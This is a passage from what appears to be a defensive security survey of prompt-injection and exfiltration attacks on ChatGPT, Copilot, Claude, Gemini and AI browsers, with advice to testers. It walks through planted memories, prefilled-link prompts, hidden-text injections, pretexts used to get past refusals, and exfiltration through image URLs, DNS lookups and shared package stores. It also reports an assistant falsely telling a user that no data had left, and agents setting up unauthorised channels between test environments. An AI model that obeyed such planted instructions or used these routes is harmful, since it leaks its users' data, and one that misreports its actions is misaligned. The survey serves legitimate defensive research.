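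Tenable's version came about six months after Rehberger's second report and got past the separate browsing model. SearchGPT could not write memories itself, but it could print instructions that led ChatGPT to write them. The stored instruction then leaked private data with each response through the Bing addresses. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025), getting the report to OpenAI took a week because support staff kept referring Tenable to the bug bounty site, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable delivered the full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for updates six times by 16 March 2025. The advisory describes the flaw as unpatched. If the August 2025 link check blocks the leak through Bing addresses, the memory would remain but could send out little data, as was the case after the 2024 fix.

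Testers should therefore check memory after every injection attempt, including those that seem to fail. In Rehberger's tests, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice that opened to show what it had saved. Starting a new conversation then shows whether the saved note has any effect. ChatGPT's newer memory also draws on summaries of past conversations, so an empty list of saved notes may not prove that nothing carried over.

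### Links with the prompt already filled in

Most chat assistants let a web address contain a prompt, usually after the characters `?q=`. Someone who follows the link finds the prompt already in the chat box. This is handy for shortcuts and for buttons on other websites. It is also especially useful to attackers, because the model receives the text as if the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust text from web pages doesn't guard against these prompts, and ChatGPT's separate browsing model doesn't process them.

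The risk from a link containing a prompt depends largely on whether the product sends the prompt automatically or waits for the user to press Enter. ChatGPT sent it automatically. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that Tenable reported this on 15 April 2025 and that OpenAI had released a fix to all users by 30 April. Tenable tried the attack again on 6 May, and it still worked. OpenAI asked for suggestions and reported a second fix on 11 July, three days before Tenable intended to publish. With this fix, ChatGPT's website decides whether to allow automatic sending by using information in the browser's request that shows whether the visitor came from another website. Tenable's November report describes the link but doesn't mention the second fix, so someone who read only that report would think the flaw was still open.

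Microsoft (2026) found that companies were already placing these links on the web to plant memories in several assistants, so that the assistants would later recommend those companies. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* reports more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, many of them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The evidence shows attempts at advertising, and their effectiveness varied. Most disclosures leave open whether anyone has used the technique outside research, but in this case ordinary businesses did. They didn't need a way to get data out of the product, because a biased recommendation reaches the victim inside it.

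### Three links into Copilot

In 2026, the data-security company Varonis published three Copilot flaws, which it called Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Each attack began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, using a link whose prompt ran as soon as the page opened. Varonis first tried to have Copilot put the user's name into a web address and fetch it, but Copilot's safeguards blocked this. Copilot usually wouldn't fetch an address without a reason, so the researchers disguised the request as a puzzle. Copilot also removed sensitive details from the address, but in Varonis' tests it did so only on the first request. When Varonis had it fetch an address containing a made-up secret phrase, then fetch it again, the phrase was missing the first time and intact the second. Varonis guesses that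 Microsoft checked only the first request to save time, which is plausible, but the test doesn't show it.

The opening prompt also told Copilot to follow whatever the attacker's server sent back. Each reply from the server contained the next question, so the attacker could choose questions based on what Copilot had already revealed. A security program that inspected the link would not see most of these questions. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), Varonis obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Varonis's claim that there is no limit to the amount or type of data describes what the method would allow in principle. Microsoft had known of the flaw since August 2025 and confirmed the fix in January 2026. Business customers of Microsoft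 365 Copilot were not affected.

Taler (2026) recounts in *SearchLeak* that Varonis tried the link technique from Reprompt on Copilot's enterprise search and was surprised when it worked, since businesses were supposed to have additional protection. The link carried instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of a picture. To defend against this, Microsoft converted the finished answer into a form that the browser would show as plain text, and used a content security policy that blocked pictures from unknown sites.

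The first defence failed because Microsoft's conversion began only after the model had finished writing the answer. Copilot displays the answer as it is written, so the browser had already requested the picture. The second defence allowed pictures from bing.com. Bing's search by image fetches a picture from any address in the request, so Bing's own servers delivered the email title to Taler's server. EchoLeak had used Teams as a relay in the same way a year earlier. Tenable's attack on ChatGPT used a different Bing feature, which only forwarded the visitor. When testers check a list of approved sites, they should look at each site for anything that fetches content from an address supplied by a stranger or forwards visitors to it.

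Taler's demonstration extracted the title of an email, which can expose a login code because many services put one there. He also lists exposure of meeting notes and salary files, and account takeover, among the consequences. Copilot could read such notes and files on the user's behalf, but he describes no demonstration of an account takeover. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026), found no evidence of malicious use.

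Microsoft rates the vulnerability, CVE-2026-42824, "critical" on its own scale, but the CVSS score is 6.5, which is only "medium". The score is low partly because the attack requires a click. Taking NIST's values for EchoLeak and changing only user interaction, from "none" (0.85) to "required" (0.62), lowers exploitability from about 3.887 to 2.835. Adding the impact of 3.595 gives 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

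Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a vulnerability in the consumer version of Copilot that the researchers found by questioning Copilot about itself. They asked how a link could make a prompt run without the user pressing Enter. Copilot answered that it could not and explained why, and they turned each explanation into another question. Eventually Copilot described an undocumented addition to the link that had once done this, and the protections Microsoft had used to disable it. The researchers built the link and it worked, which showed that the addition existed and had not been disabled. A model can easily invent details about its own software, so Copilot's answers counted as evidence only after Varonis had tried the link.

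CoSnitch reached further into the user's accounts than Reprompt. If the victim had connected Gmail, the prompt could search the mailbox and send the result out by asking Copilot to summarise a web address that contained it. In its tests, Varonis extracted a sender's email address and the text of an email containing a password. Varonis also found that a web page could plant a memory when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page, without any special link. In one example, the memory made Copilot later describe a known vulnerability as harmless. Varonis writes that such a memory persists "forever", but also that the user can delete it in the settings, so it lasts only until then. Changing a password or signing out would not remove it.

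Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no exploitation. TechRadar reported that Microsoft scored the flaw at 8.8. Microsoft has not published how the fix works. TechRadar suggested, explicitly as a guess, that Copilot no longer discloses its safeguards, but that change alone would leave the link working for anyone who already knew it.

Microsoft knew about CoSnitch, the last of these three to be published, a month before it repaired Reprompt, so the order of publication does not show Varonis bypassing each repair in turn. The Next Web describes EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, each bypassing what the previous fix should have protected, but they span a year and involve different products or different ways in. The dates do support a narrower criticism of Microsoft. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot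 AI attack took just a single click to compromise users* described the January repair as blocking prompt injection through web addresses, but by Varonis's account another address could still start a prompt in the same product until Microsoft closed it in August. A tester who hears that a vendor has fixed a prefilled link should try every other page that accepts one, and every other setting the link can contain.

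### Claude.ai and the approved destination

Claude's version of the feature waited for the user to press Enter, so the user could read the prompt first. In March 2026 Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing the accounts and permissions of AI agents, published a way around this safeguard. Luz (2026) shows in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* that the link could contain formatting code that the text box did not display but Claude received in full. The user might see only a request to summarise the news and unknowingly send hidden text with it. The hidden text appeared in the conversation only after Claude had acted on it.

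Luz wanted a way to send out stolen text that would work on an account with no connectors. Claude's tool for fetching web pages wouldn't work because Claude refused suspicious addresses and the tool was not available for the first message of a conversation. The sandbox in which Claude runs code could connect only to a short list of approved destinations, including Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their software. Luz first considered sending the text there as a prompt under the attacker's account, but Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts they have sent. Luz instead used Anthropic's file-storage service. Claude uploaded the text as a file to the attacker's storage, and the attacker later had Claude read it out.

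In the demonstration, Claude searched the user's past conversations, picked a prompt about health and uploaded it. Luz reports that this worked "consistently" but does not give the number of attempts. The request needed an innocent-sounding pretext to get past Claude's training. The sandbox's list worked as designed but did not stop the upload, because it checked which company received the data and not whose account.

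This exit was publicly known before Oasis published. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a note from 14 January, Willison (2026) reported that the company PromptArmor had used it against Cowork, another Anthropic product, to take files the assistant could access. Oasis added the hidden prompt, the theft of past conversations from an ordinary Claude.ai account, and a means of delivery, which was a page on claude.com that forwarded visitors to any address. Google requires the address displayed in an ad to match the site it links to, so an ad using that page could display claude.com and lead to the attacker's link. Luz shows the settings and preview of such an ad, but does not show a visitor arriving through one.

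Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before publication. The other two flaws were at that point "being addressed". *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a shorter account that Oasis last updated on 27 May 2026, repeats that phrase. Because the phrase dates from March, it is weak evidence of whether the flaws were still open in May and no evidence of what happened later. With the hidden text gone, a user who reads the whole prompt before pressing Enter can see what the link would have Claude do. But the route for sending data out does not depend on links, so any other successful injection could try it for as long as it remained open.

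### Warnings that seem to come from the assistant

An attacker can also harm a user without taking anything from the conversation. *ChatGPhish*, published by the identity-security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes an attack through pages that a user asks ChatGPT to summarise. The researchers added instructions to the description page of a software project on GitHub, opened it in Firefox and used the browser's option to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave a proper summary, followed by a false alert about a new device on the user's account and a link to the researchers' site. Nothing marked the alert as text from the page. To check that the behaviour was not specific to GitHub, the researchers repeated the test on their own web page and got the same result. Firefox only passed the page's text to ChatGPT, and Permiso does not consider this a browser flaw.

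In a second version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code. The user's phone reads the web address from the code, so the user never sees it on the computer and a company's protections there cannot inspect it. In a third, ChatGPT loaded a picture from a server the researchers chose, which recorded the visitor's IP address, browser and the time of the answer. This confirmed that someone had read the page through ChatGPT but revealed nothing from the chat. The link check may have let the picture through because its address was fixed. OpenAI's newer check looks for addresses that the model has composed, and a fixed one could pass if the crawler had already seen it. Permiso does not say whether the crawler had seen this one.

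Tenable had demonstrated the basic trick six months earlier, getting both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to end a blog summary with a malicious link. Permiso added the disguise of a security notice in ChatGPT's own layout, which gives the user a reason to click at once. Permiso tested only what ChatGPT displayed, so how many users would click is unknown. Willison's test for data theft would not detect this attack, because the attack involves no private data until the user types a password into the fake site.

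OpenAI's response was confusing. Permiso sent its first report on 29 April 2026, under a title that also claimed cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run on the victim's page. OpenAI replied the next day that the report lacked the details needed to reproduce the problem, and marked it "Not Reproducible". Permiso sent a revised report on 1 May with screenshots and a narrower title. OpenAI marked that one "Not Applicable" and later called it a duplicate of somebody else's earlier report, which does not mean that OpenAI accepted the problem as a vulnerability or intended to fix it. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published its findings three weeks later, with no mention of a fix.

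## Assistants that act in browsers, calendars and connected accounts

If Nina's assistant can only read and answer, an instruction hidden in an email can leak her data or show her a false warning. Newer assistants also press buttons, fill in forms, send messages and delete files, so the same instruction could cancel Friday's dinner or email her landlord in her name. The email would come from her real account, and the mail provider's records would show an ordinary action by a logged-in user. Some of these actions, such as sending the email, can't be undone.

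Attackers can also use an assistant's actions to get data out. They can have it post the data in a comment or share it in a file instead of putting it in an image URL, so the link checks and content security policies described earlier don't stop this.

### One agent, logged in everywhere

Under a browser rule called the same-origin policy, a script from one site can't read pages from another, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the Gmail page in the next. The browser enforces the rule by checking which site each script came from.

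An AI agent reads a page, chooses a next step and opens the next page with the user's logins. The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts on one site from accessing data on another, but it doesn't apply to text in the model's context. If a forum comment instructs the agent to open Gmail, the agent can do so without the forum's code accessing Gmail, and the browser treats the visit as the user's own.

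In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity, would follow instructions hidden in a web page. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, then clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. With no further action from the user, Comet looked up the user's email address on the Perplexity account page, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

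Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent, but the demonstration is specific and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. Brave reported it on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete, but by 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings on 20 August, then added a note that further testing had found Comet still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Brave described more bugs in AI browsers that October, and Willison could not tell from its post whether the vendors had fixed them.

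The browser-security company LayerX later tested six products with a web page containing a puzzle game that led the agent to the user's GitHub repository and had it copy login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reports that LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real credentials, and that none of the six agents flagged the theft. LayerX disclosed the technique, which it called BioShocking, in June 2026.

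The vendors had known about the flaw for months before it was made public. According to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, OpenAI fixed it in its Atlas browser, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Anthropic tried to patch its Claude extension, but LayerX says the patch failed. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* gives the date of the report to Perplexity as 20 October 2025, about eight months before publication.

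### The poisoned document

Connectors give an assistant similar access without a browser. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity used one document to take secrets from a Google Drive account linked to ChatGPT.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with instructions hidden in tiny white text. When the user uploaded it and asked for a summary, ChatGPT instead searched the connected Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. To get around ChatGPT's tendency to resist handling secrets, the instructions included a story about a developer with a deadline. They then told ChatGPT to put the keys in the web address of an image.

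OpenAI's `url_safe` check blocked the first address but accepted pictures stored on Azure Blob, a Microsoft service where any customer can host a file and log requests for it, including text added to the file's address. Rehberger had found the same weakness in other approved domains. The stolen keys were in a demonstration account, according to OODA Loop's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak Secret Data via ChatGPT*.

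Accounts of what the victim must do differ, as they did for EchoLeak. Zenity's write-up calls the attack "0click" but describes the user uploading the file. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough, because an unrelated request could cause ChatGPT to retrieve it. That is plausible for an assistant that searches the user's Drive, but Zenity documents only the upload version step by step. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* claims that attackers can move through a company's systems while "bypassing the human entirely", which is more than this demonstration shows.

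Zenity also reported flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein, Google Gemini and other agent tools. TRT World (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft quickly issued patches, while "some providers" dismissed the findings as intended behaviour. It doesn't say whether those providers included Google or Salesforce. As with EchoLeak, an attack can cross a boundary while every permission works as designed, so a vendor could not rule out a vulnerability by arguing that the agent only used access the user had granted.

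### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini mainly through the titles of calendar invitations. If a user's calendar accepts invitations from everyone, a stranger's invitation appears in it automatically. Nassi and Cohen are at Israeli universities, and Yair works for the security company SafeBreach. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, SafeBreach noted that Calendar shows only five events at first and hides a sixth under "Show more", though Gemini still reads it.

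Gemini uses separate agents for the calendar, home devices and other services, and only a central model, the orchestrator, can start them. This design should have limited the damage, because the calendar agent can't open a window itself. But the orchestrator receives the calendar agent's output, which includes event titles. The planted title contained an instruction to wait until the user wrote something like "thanks" and then call the home agent. Tenable's instructions passed from SearchGPT to ChatGPT in much the same way.

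Using their own accounts, the researchers got Gemini to open windows, switch on a boiler and delete a calendar event. On Android phones, Gemini could also launch other apps. It started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and it opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location and the titles of six meetings. An instruction in one email's subject line made Gemini extract the subject of another email.

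The paper counts 14 scenarios, though its text describes no separate experiment for phishing, disinformation or a self-spreading email worm. It rates four scenarios as critical (the worm, the video stream, the opened windows and the email theft), two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. Ten of the 14, or 71%, are therefore rated high or above. The abstract gives 73%, which matches 11 of 15, probably because it counts the Zoom attack twice, once for each way of delivering it.

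The researchers rated the attacks themselves, on a scale adapted from a car-industry standard. Each rating combines the worst harm an attack could do with its likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The table gives the scores that the paper's descriptions imply for most of the attacks, and the paper's estimate of the same scores after a vendor installs a set of defences.

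| Factor | Attacks as demonstrated | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 ("very likely") | 1.17 ("unlikely") |

None of the six factors measures how often an attack succeeds, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt. The worst-harm rule also produces some odd results. Opening a window is rated "critical" because someone could photograph the user through it, while the risk of burglary is rated only "severe".

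The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks. It validated the changes through internal testing.

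The researchers estimate that the defences they list could bring every risk down to "medium" or lower, but they did not retest Gemini. The margin is also small, because "unlikely" covers averages below 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and return the six most serious risks to "high".

### Forged clicks and commands in Claude for Chrome

In the Comet and Gemini attacks, the model read an attacker's instructions and followed them. An attacker can also forge a user action, so that the software around the model treats the request as the user's own. As with prefilled links, training the model to distrust web pages doesn't prevent this.

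Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude see the user's pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* and acknowledged that such agents need stronger safeguards. In January 2026, Zenity warned that the extension is always logged in and acts under the user's identity, according to ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026).

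In April 2026, LayerX reported a flaw, later known as ClaudeBleed, in Claude's browser extension. The extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking where the script came from, so another extension in the same browser could pose as Claude's website and give Claude instructions. LayerX used this to share a private Drive file with an outsider and copy code from a private repository. It also had Claude email out a summary of the user's last five messages and then delete the sent copy. LayerX says the attack needs no user interaction, but the victim must first have installed the rogue extension.

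The ShadowPrompt flaw let any website send instructions to Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome through an outdated component from the supplier Arkose Labs. The component ran on a subdomain that the extension trusted. According to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patches ShadowPrompt vulnerability in Claude Chrome extension*, version 1.0.41 fixed the flaw in January 2026.

Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that someone had already reported ClaudeBleed and that the next release would remove the faulty code. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the code but added approval steps, which LayerX then bypassed. Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so a rogue extension could no longer write its own instructions.

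On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks by faking a click on claude.ai, because Claude for Chrome did not check that a person had made the click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. This flaw is much narrower than ClaudeBleed. The demonstration showed a task starting, and The Hacker News (2026) describes no way for the attacker to collect what Claude reads, though a hidden instruction in one of the emails might provide one.

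Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* dates version 1.0.80 to 7 July. The Hacker News unpacked that version and found the same code. Outsiders could check this because the extension runs on the user's computer. As of 14 July there was no patch.

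### A forged request that plants a memory

An attacker can also forge requests to a user's account without a browser extension. In October 2025, LayerX described a cross-site request forgery attack on ChatGPT. In this type of attack, a malicious page makes the user's browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the login automatically, so the site treats the request as the user's. LayerX used such a request to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, where it could affect later conversations on any device.

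This vulnerability affected ChatGPT in any browser, although LayerX presented it as the first in Atlas, then OpenAI's new browser. Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default. In the demonstration, the planted memory made ChatGPT add a line to a program it was writing, and that line would fetch code from the attacker's server. The attack could "execute remote code", as claimed, only if the user ran the program, and ChatGPT showed a mild warning.

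The same post reports that in a phishing test, separate from the memory attack, Atlas let through 97 of 103 malicious pages, or 94%. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* misreports the 97 pages as 97%. It also mentions the company NeuralTrust's earlier finding that text in Atlas's address bar could carry a prompt injection.

### Asking the user first

The main safeguard against all these attacks is to make the agent ask the user before it does anything sensitive. The disclosures give a rough idea of how well this works.

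| Attack | What happened to the confirmation step |
|---|---|
| Comet, July 2025 | No confirmation interrupted the attack |
| ChatGPT connectors, August 2025 | No confirmation interrupted the attack |
| Gemini invitations, early 2025 | Google strengthened confirmations afterwards |
| ClaudeBleed, April 2026 | Claude asked, and LayerX forged the user's approval |
| ClaudeBleed after the May 2026 update | Claude asked, but LayerX could start a session in which it did not |
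| Forged click, July 2026 | An approval box stopped the task by default, but not in "Act without asking" mode |

The approval step in Claude's default mode is the clearest example of a safeguard that works. A rogue extension can forge a click to start a task, but it can't press the approval button, because the button is in a side panel that other extensions can't reach. The user has to approve before Claude reads anything.

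ClaudeBleed shows how an approval step can fail. Kovacs reported that LayerX's script sent confirmation messages repeatedly until Claude accepted one. LayerX concluded that the extension did not tie an approval to a particular action, and recommended single-use approvals valid only for the action the user saw. LayerX also changed the labels on a web page so that Claude mistook a sharing button for something harmless. If an approval box repeats the assistant's mistaken description of a step, a user could read it carefully and still approve the wrong action.

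In the ChatGPT connector attack, ChatGPT searched a Drive that the user had connected and displayed a picture. Neither step looks dangerous alone, so most people wouldn't think either needed confirmation. Requiring confirmation before every search would also mean constant prompts.

None of these disclosures includes data on how often users approve requests out of habit, but Anthropic's 2025 test results can illustrate the effect. According to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% when Claude acted autonomously. Willison called the remaining rate "catastrophic". If an approval box appeared before every harmful action and Claude otherwise behaved the same, a user who rejected half of the harmful requests would lower the rate to 5.6%, while one who approved 95% of them would lower it only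 to 10.6%.

Some users turn off Claude's approval prompts with the "Act without asking" setting, which LayerX says exists to let Claude work without repeated interruptions. Manifold scored its forged click at 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on, because the task then runs silently. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advises users to switch the setting off, which restores the prompts but doesn't fix the flaw.

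An approval can also come to cover more than the user agreed to. *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей*, a summary of four studies in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports PromptArmor's finding that connectors often gain new functions without the user's control. For example, a user might approve a tool that can only read her calendar, and the tool might later gain the ability to delete events.

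Nassi and colleagues doubt that vendors should rely on users at all, since most are not security experts. One of their proposals is to run a request twice, with and without the outside content, and ask the user only if the resulting actions differ. Gemini would then ask Nina before an invitation could make it open her windows, but not each time she checked her calendar. They did not test this on Gemini, and running each request twice would roughly double the work. Chaikin and Sahib would still ask users to confirm sensitive steps such as sending an email. They would also separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing, so that an assistant summarising a Reddit page has no access to Gmail.

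OpenAI took a similar approach with Atlas. Fortune (2025) describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users alert on sensitive sites. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations. Logged-out mode protects better against theft from accounts than Watch Mode does, because it works even if the user isn't paying attention. But it can't be used for a task like Nina's, which starts with finding an email.

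A tester should therefore try each attack with confirmations on and off, and record exactly what the approval box shows. Nina has a better chance of noticing that she never wrote an email if the box shows the recipient and the full message instead of just "Send email?"

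## Flaws in the surrounding software: sandboxes, previews and accounts

An approval box protects a user's data only if the data can't leave by a route that skips the box. In 2026, researchers found several such routes in the ordinary software around ChatGPT's model: a name-lookup service, a store of software packages, and the window that previews web pages. One of these flaws let a stranger read chats that the victim had never shared.

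A tester can first examine this software without the model, starting by listing the places where code runs or a stranger's content appears. For each place, the tester finds out which services it can contact, including internal ones hidden from users, and tries to send a harmless marker, such as a random word, across every boundary that should stop it. The tester needs two test accounts, because some flaws show up only when one account can read what the other wrote. If the marker gets across, the tester can then check whether a prompt would make the model send something private the same way.

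### Name lookups that crossed the sandbox

ChatGPT runs programs in a container, a small isolated Linux system on OpenAI's servers. The container blocked ordinary internet connections, but *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), by the research arm of the security company Check Point, describes how data could still get out through the Domain Name System (DNS).

DNS finds the numerical address for a name such as example.com. A program sends the full name to a nearby server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't know the answer, it passes the name along until it reaches the server responsible for example.com. If a program looks up "smith-diabetes.example.com", an attacker who runs that server can read "smith-diabetes" in its log, even though the program never connects to it directly. OpenAI had blocked direct connections but left DNS lookups working as part of the container's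 normal operation.

Each lookup can carry only a little data because DNS limits a name to 253 characters. An encoding that uses 32 letters and digits needs eight characters for every five bytes, so if 180 characters of each name carry data, a lookup moves about 112 bytes. A 1,000-character summary would then take nine lookups, while a five-megabyte scan would take more than 44,000. It is therefore more practical for an attacker to have ChatGPT extract the important information first, and Check Point notes that the model's conclusions may be more valuable than the original documents.

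Check Point demonstrated this with a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can configure with instructions and files and then share. Playing the patient, the researchers described symptoms, asked for help and uploaded laboratory results that included a name. The attacker's server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment, although OpenAI's rules give the makers of custom GPTs no access to individual users' conversations. The attack also worked without a custom GPT if the victim pasted in a malicious prompt. Each new message could then leak. Check Point suggests that attackers could advertise such a prompt as a productivity trick or a way to unlock paid features. This is plausible, but the report doesn't measure how many people would paste it.

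ChatGPT normally displays an approval box showing the destination and the data when a custom GPT sends information to an outside service. No box appeared here because the data left through lookups rather than through the feature that triggers the box. The model did not refuse either. Check Point infers from the model's behaviour that it treated the container as unable to send anything out, and so did not treat the lookups as a transfer. ChatGPT's later answer is consistent with this. When the researchers asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere, it said that the data had not and that the file was in a secure internal location. Testers should therefore check the receiving server's log rather than rely on the assistant's answer.

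DNS replies can carry text too, so the researchers could send commands into the container and get the results back. These commands bypassed the model and its safety checks. The report shows control of the container but no access to other users' containers or the rest of OpenAI's network.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its report on 30 March. The report doesn't date OpenAI's discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long the channel stayed open after OpenAI knew about the problem. *Yksi prompt riitti*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, reports no signs of exploitation but doesn't say who looked for them.

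Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* concludes that AI tools need an independent security layer. Check Point sells security products, and the case supports this advice only in part. A company's filter might catch a malicious prompt as an employee pastes it. But the lookups went out from OpenAI's servers, so a product monitoring the company's network would not have detected them.

### A package store that every account could write to

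Embrace The Red reported that, until May 2024, all of a user's custom GPTs shared one container, so one GPT could read or overwrite files the user had given to another. Different users had separate containers, which were meant to keep them apart. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published in September 2026 by Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research, describes a way to cross between different users' containers.

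OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access, so they fetched software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, JFrog's package store. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all contact this store and attach notes, called properties, to its items. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, Check Point wrote a property from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. It split longer data into several pieces.

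On its own, this only let two people exchange notes, which they could have done by email. It became an attack when Check Point combined it with prompt injection. The injected instruction told ChatGPT to check the store for the attacker's commands. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it: a prompt the victim pastes, a shared conversation the victim opens and continues, or a custom GPT. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered an ordinary message from the victim. In the same turn, it found a command in the store, retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the data in the store for the attacker's session to collect.

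ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports that the victim's only clue was a small "Talked to Gmail" note beside the answer. The note is a warning sign in a conversation about something else, but it appears after ChatGPT has read the mail. eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. An unexpected request to use Gmail might have exposed the attack, though the article cites no test of this.

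The attacker in Check Point's attack needed no server, because both ends of the channel were ChatGPT sessions and the data passed through a service that the containers had permission to use. Rules about where data could be sent therefore did not stop it, and the upload from Claude to an attacker's Anthropic account defeated such rules in much the same way. A strict enough rule could have blocked ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025. In that attack, an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send Gmail data to an outside address.

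OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the Artifactory server, and the channel was already gone when Check Point completed its report. It is unclear from the published accounts whether OpenAI retired the server because of the flaw, or how its replacement handles properties. A tester can check the replacement by trying to write properties to it from a container, which doesn't need write access if it only installs packages.

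Check Point compares this case with the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents in separate test environments had set up unauthorised channels to exchange information. The technical mechanism was different, but in both cases supposedly isolated environments shared an internal service. Containers with no direct connection may therefore still be able to exchange data through a service they both use.

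### A shared link that ran code in the reader's account

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a link that anyone can open. In October 2026, Mukul Goyal and colleagues at the security firm Parameter Labs showed that opening such a link could expose the reader's own chats. The attack ran entirely in the browser, so they didn't have to deceive the reader's assistant.

Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT: link condiviso permetteva di leggere le chat private* explains that ChatGPT previews web code in a frame with a separate web address. The same-origin policy therefore prevents that code from accessing the main ChatGPT page. Frames can still send each other messages, and the browser labels each message with the sender's address, but the receiving page has to check that label itself.

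Parameter's shared conversation also contained an interactive mathematical graph. To display it, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a library with an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas, into its main page. MathLive accepted messages to the keyboard from any sender, and those messages could contain HTML, the code from which browsers build pages. The preview could not access the main page directly, but it could send HTML to MathLive, which inserted it into the page. The browser then treated the attacker's code as part of chatgpt.com. The researchers also got past the site's content security policy, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

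Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that this code could list the victim's conversations, open private ones and send parts of them to an outside server. Parameter called the flaw an account takeover because the code could use ChatGPT's internal interfaces to act for the victim. The evidence is strongest for reading conversations, since the researchers read a private chat and sent out an excerpt. The news site Lebanon24 describes other actions on the account as theoretically possible.

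In the first version of the attack, the victim had to click the preview button. In a later version, the preview opened automatically, so a logged-in user only had to open the link. In all three tests on a separate account, the researchers' code started about 4.5 seconds after the link opened. Three successes are stronger evidence here than they would be for a prompt injection, because a browser generally runs the same code in the same way.

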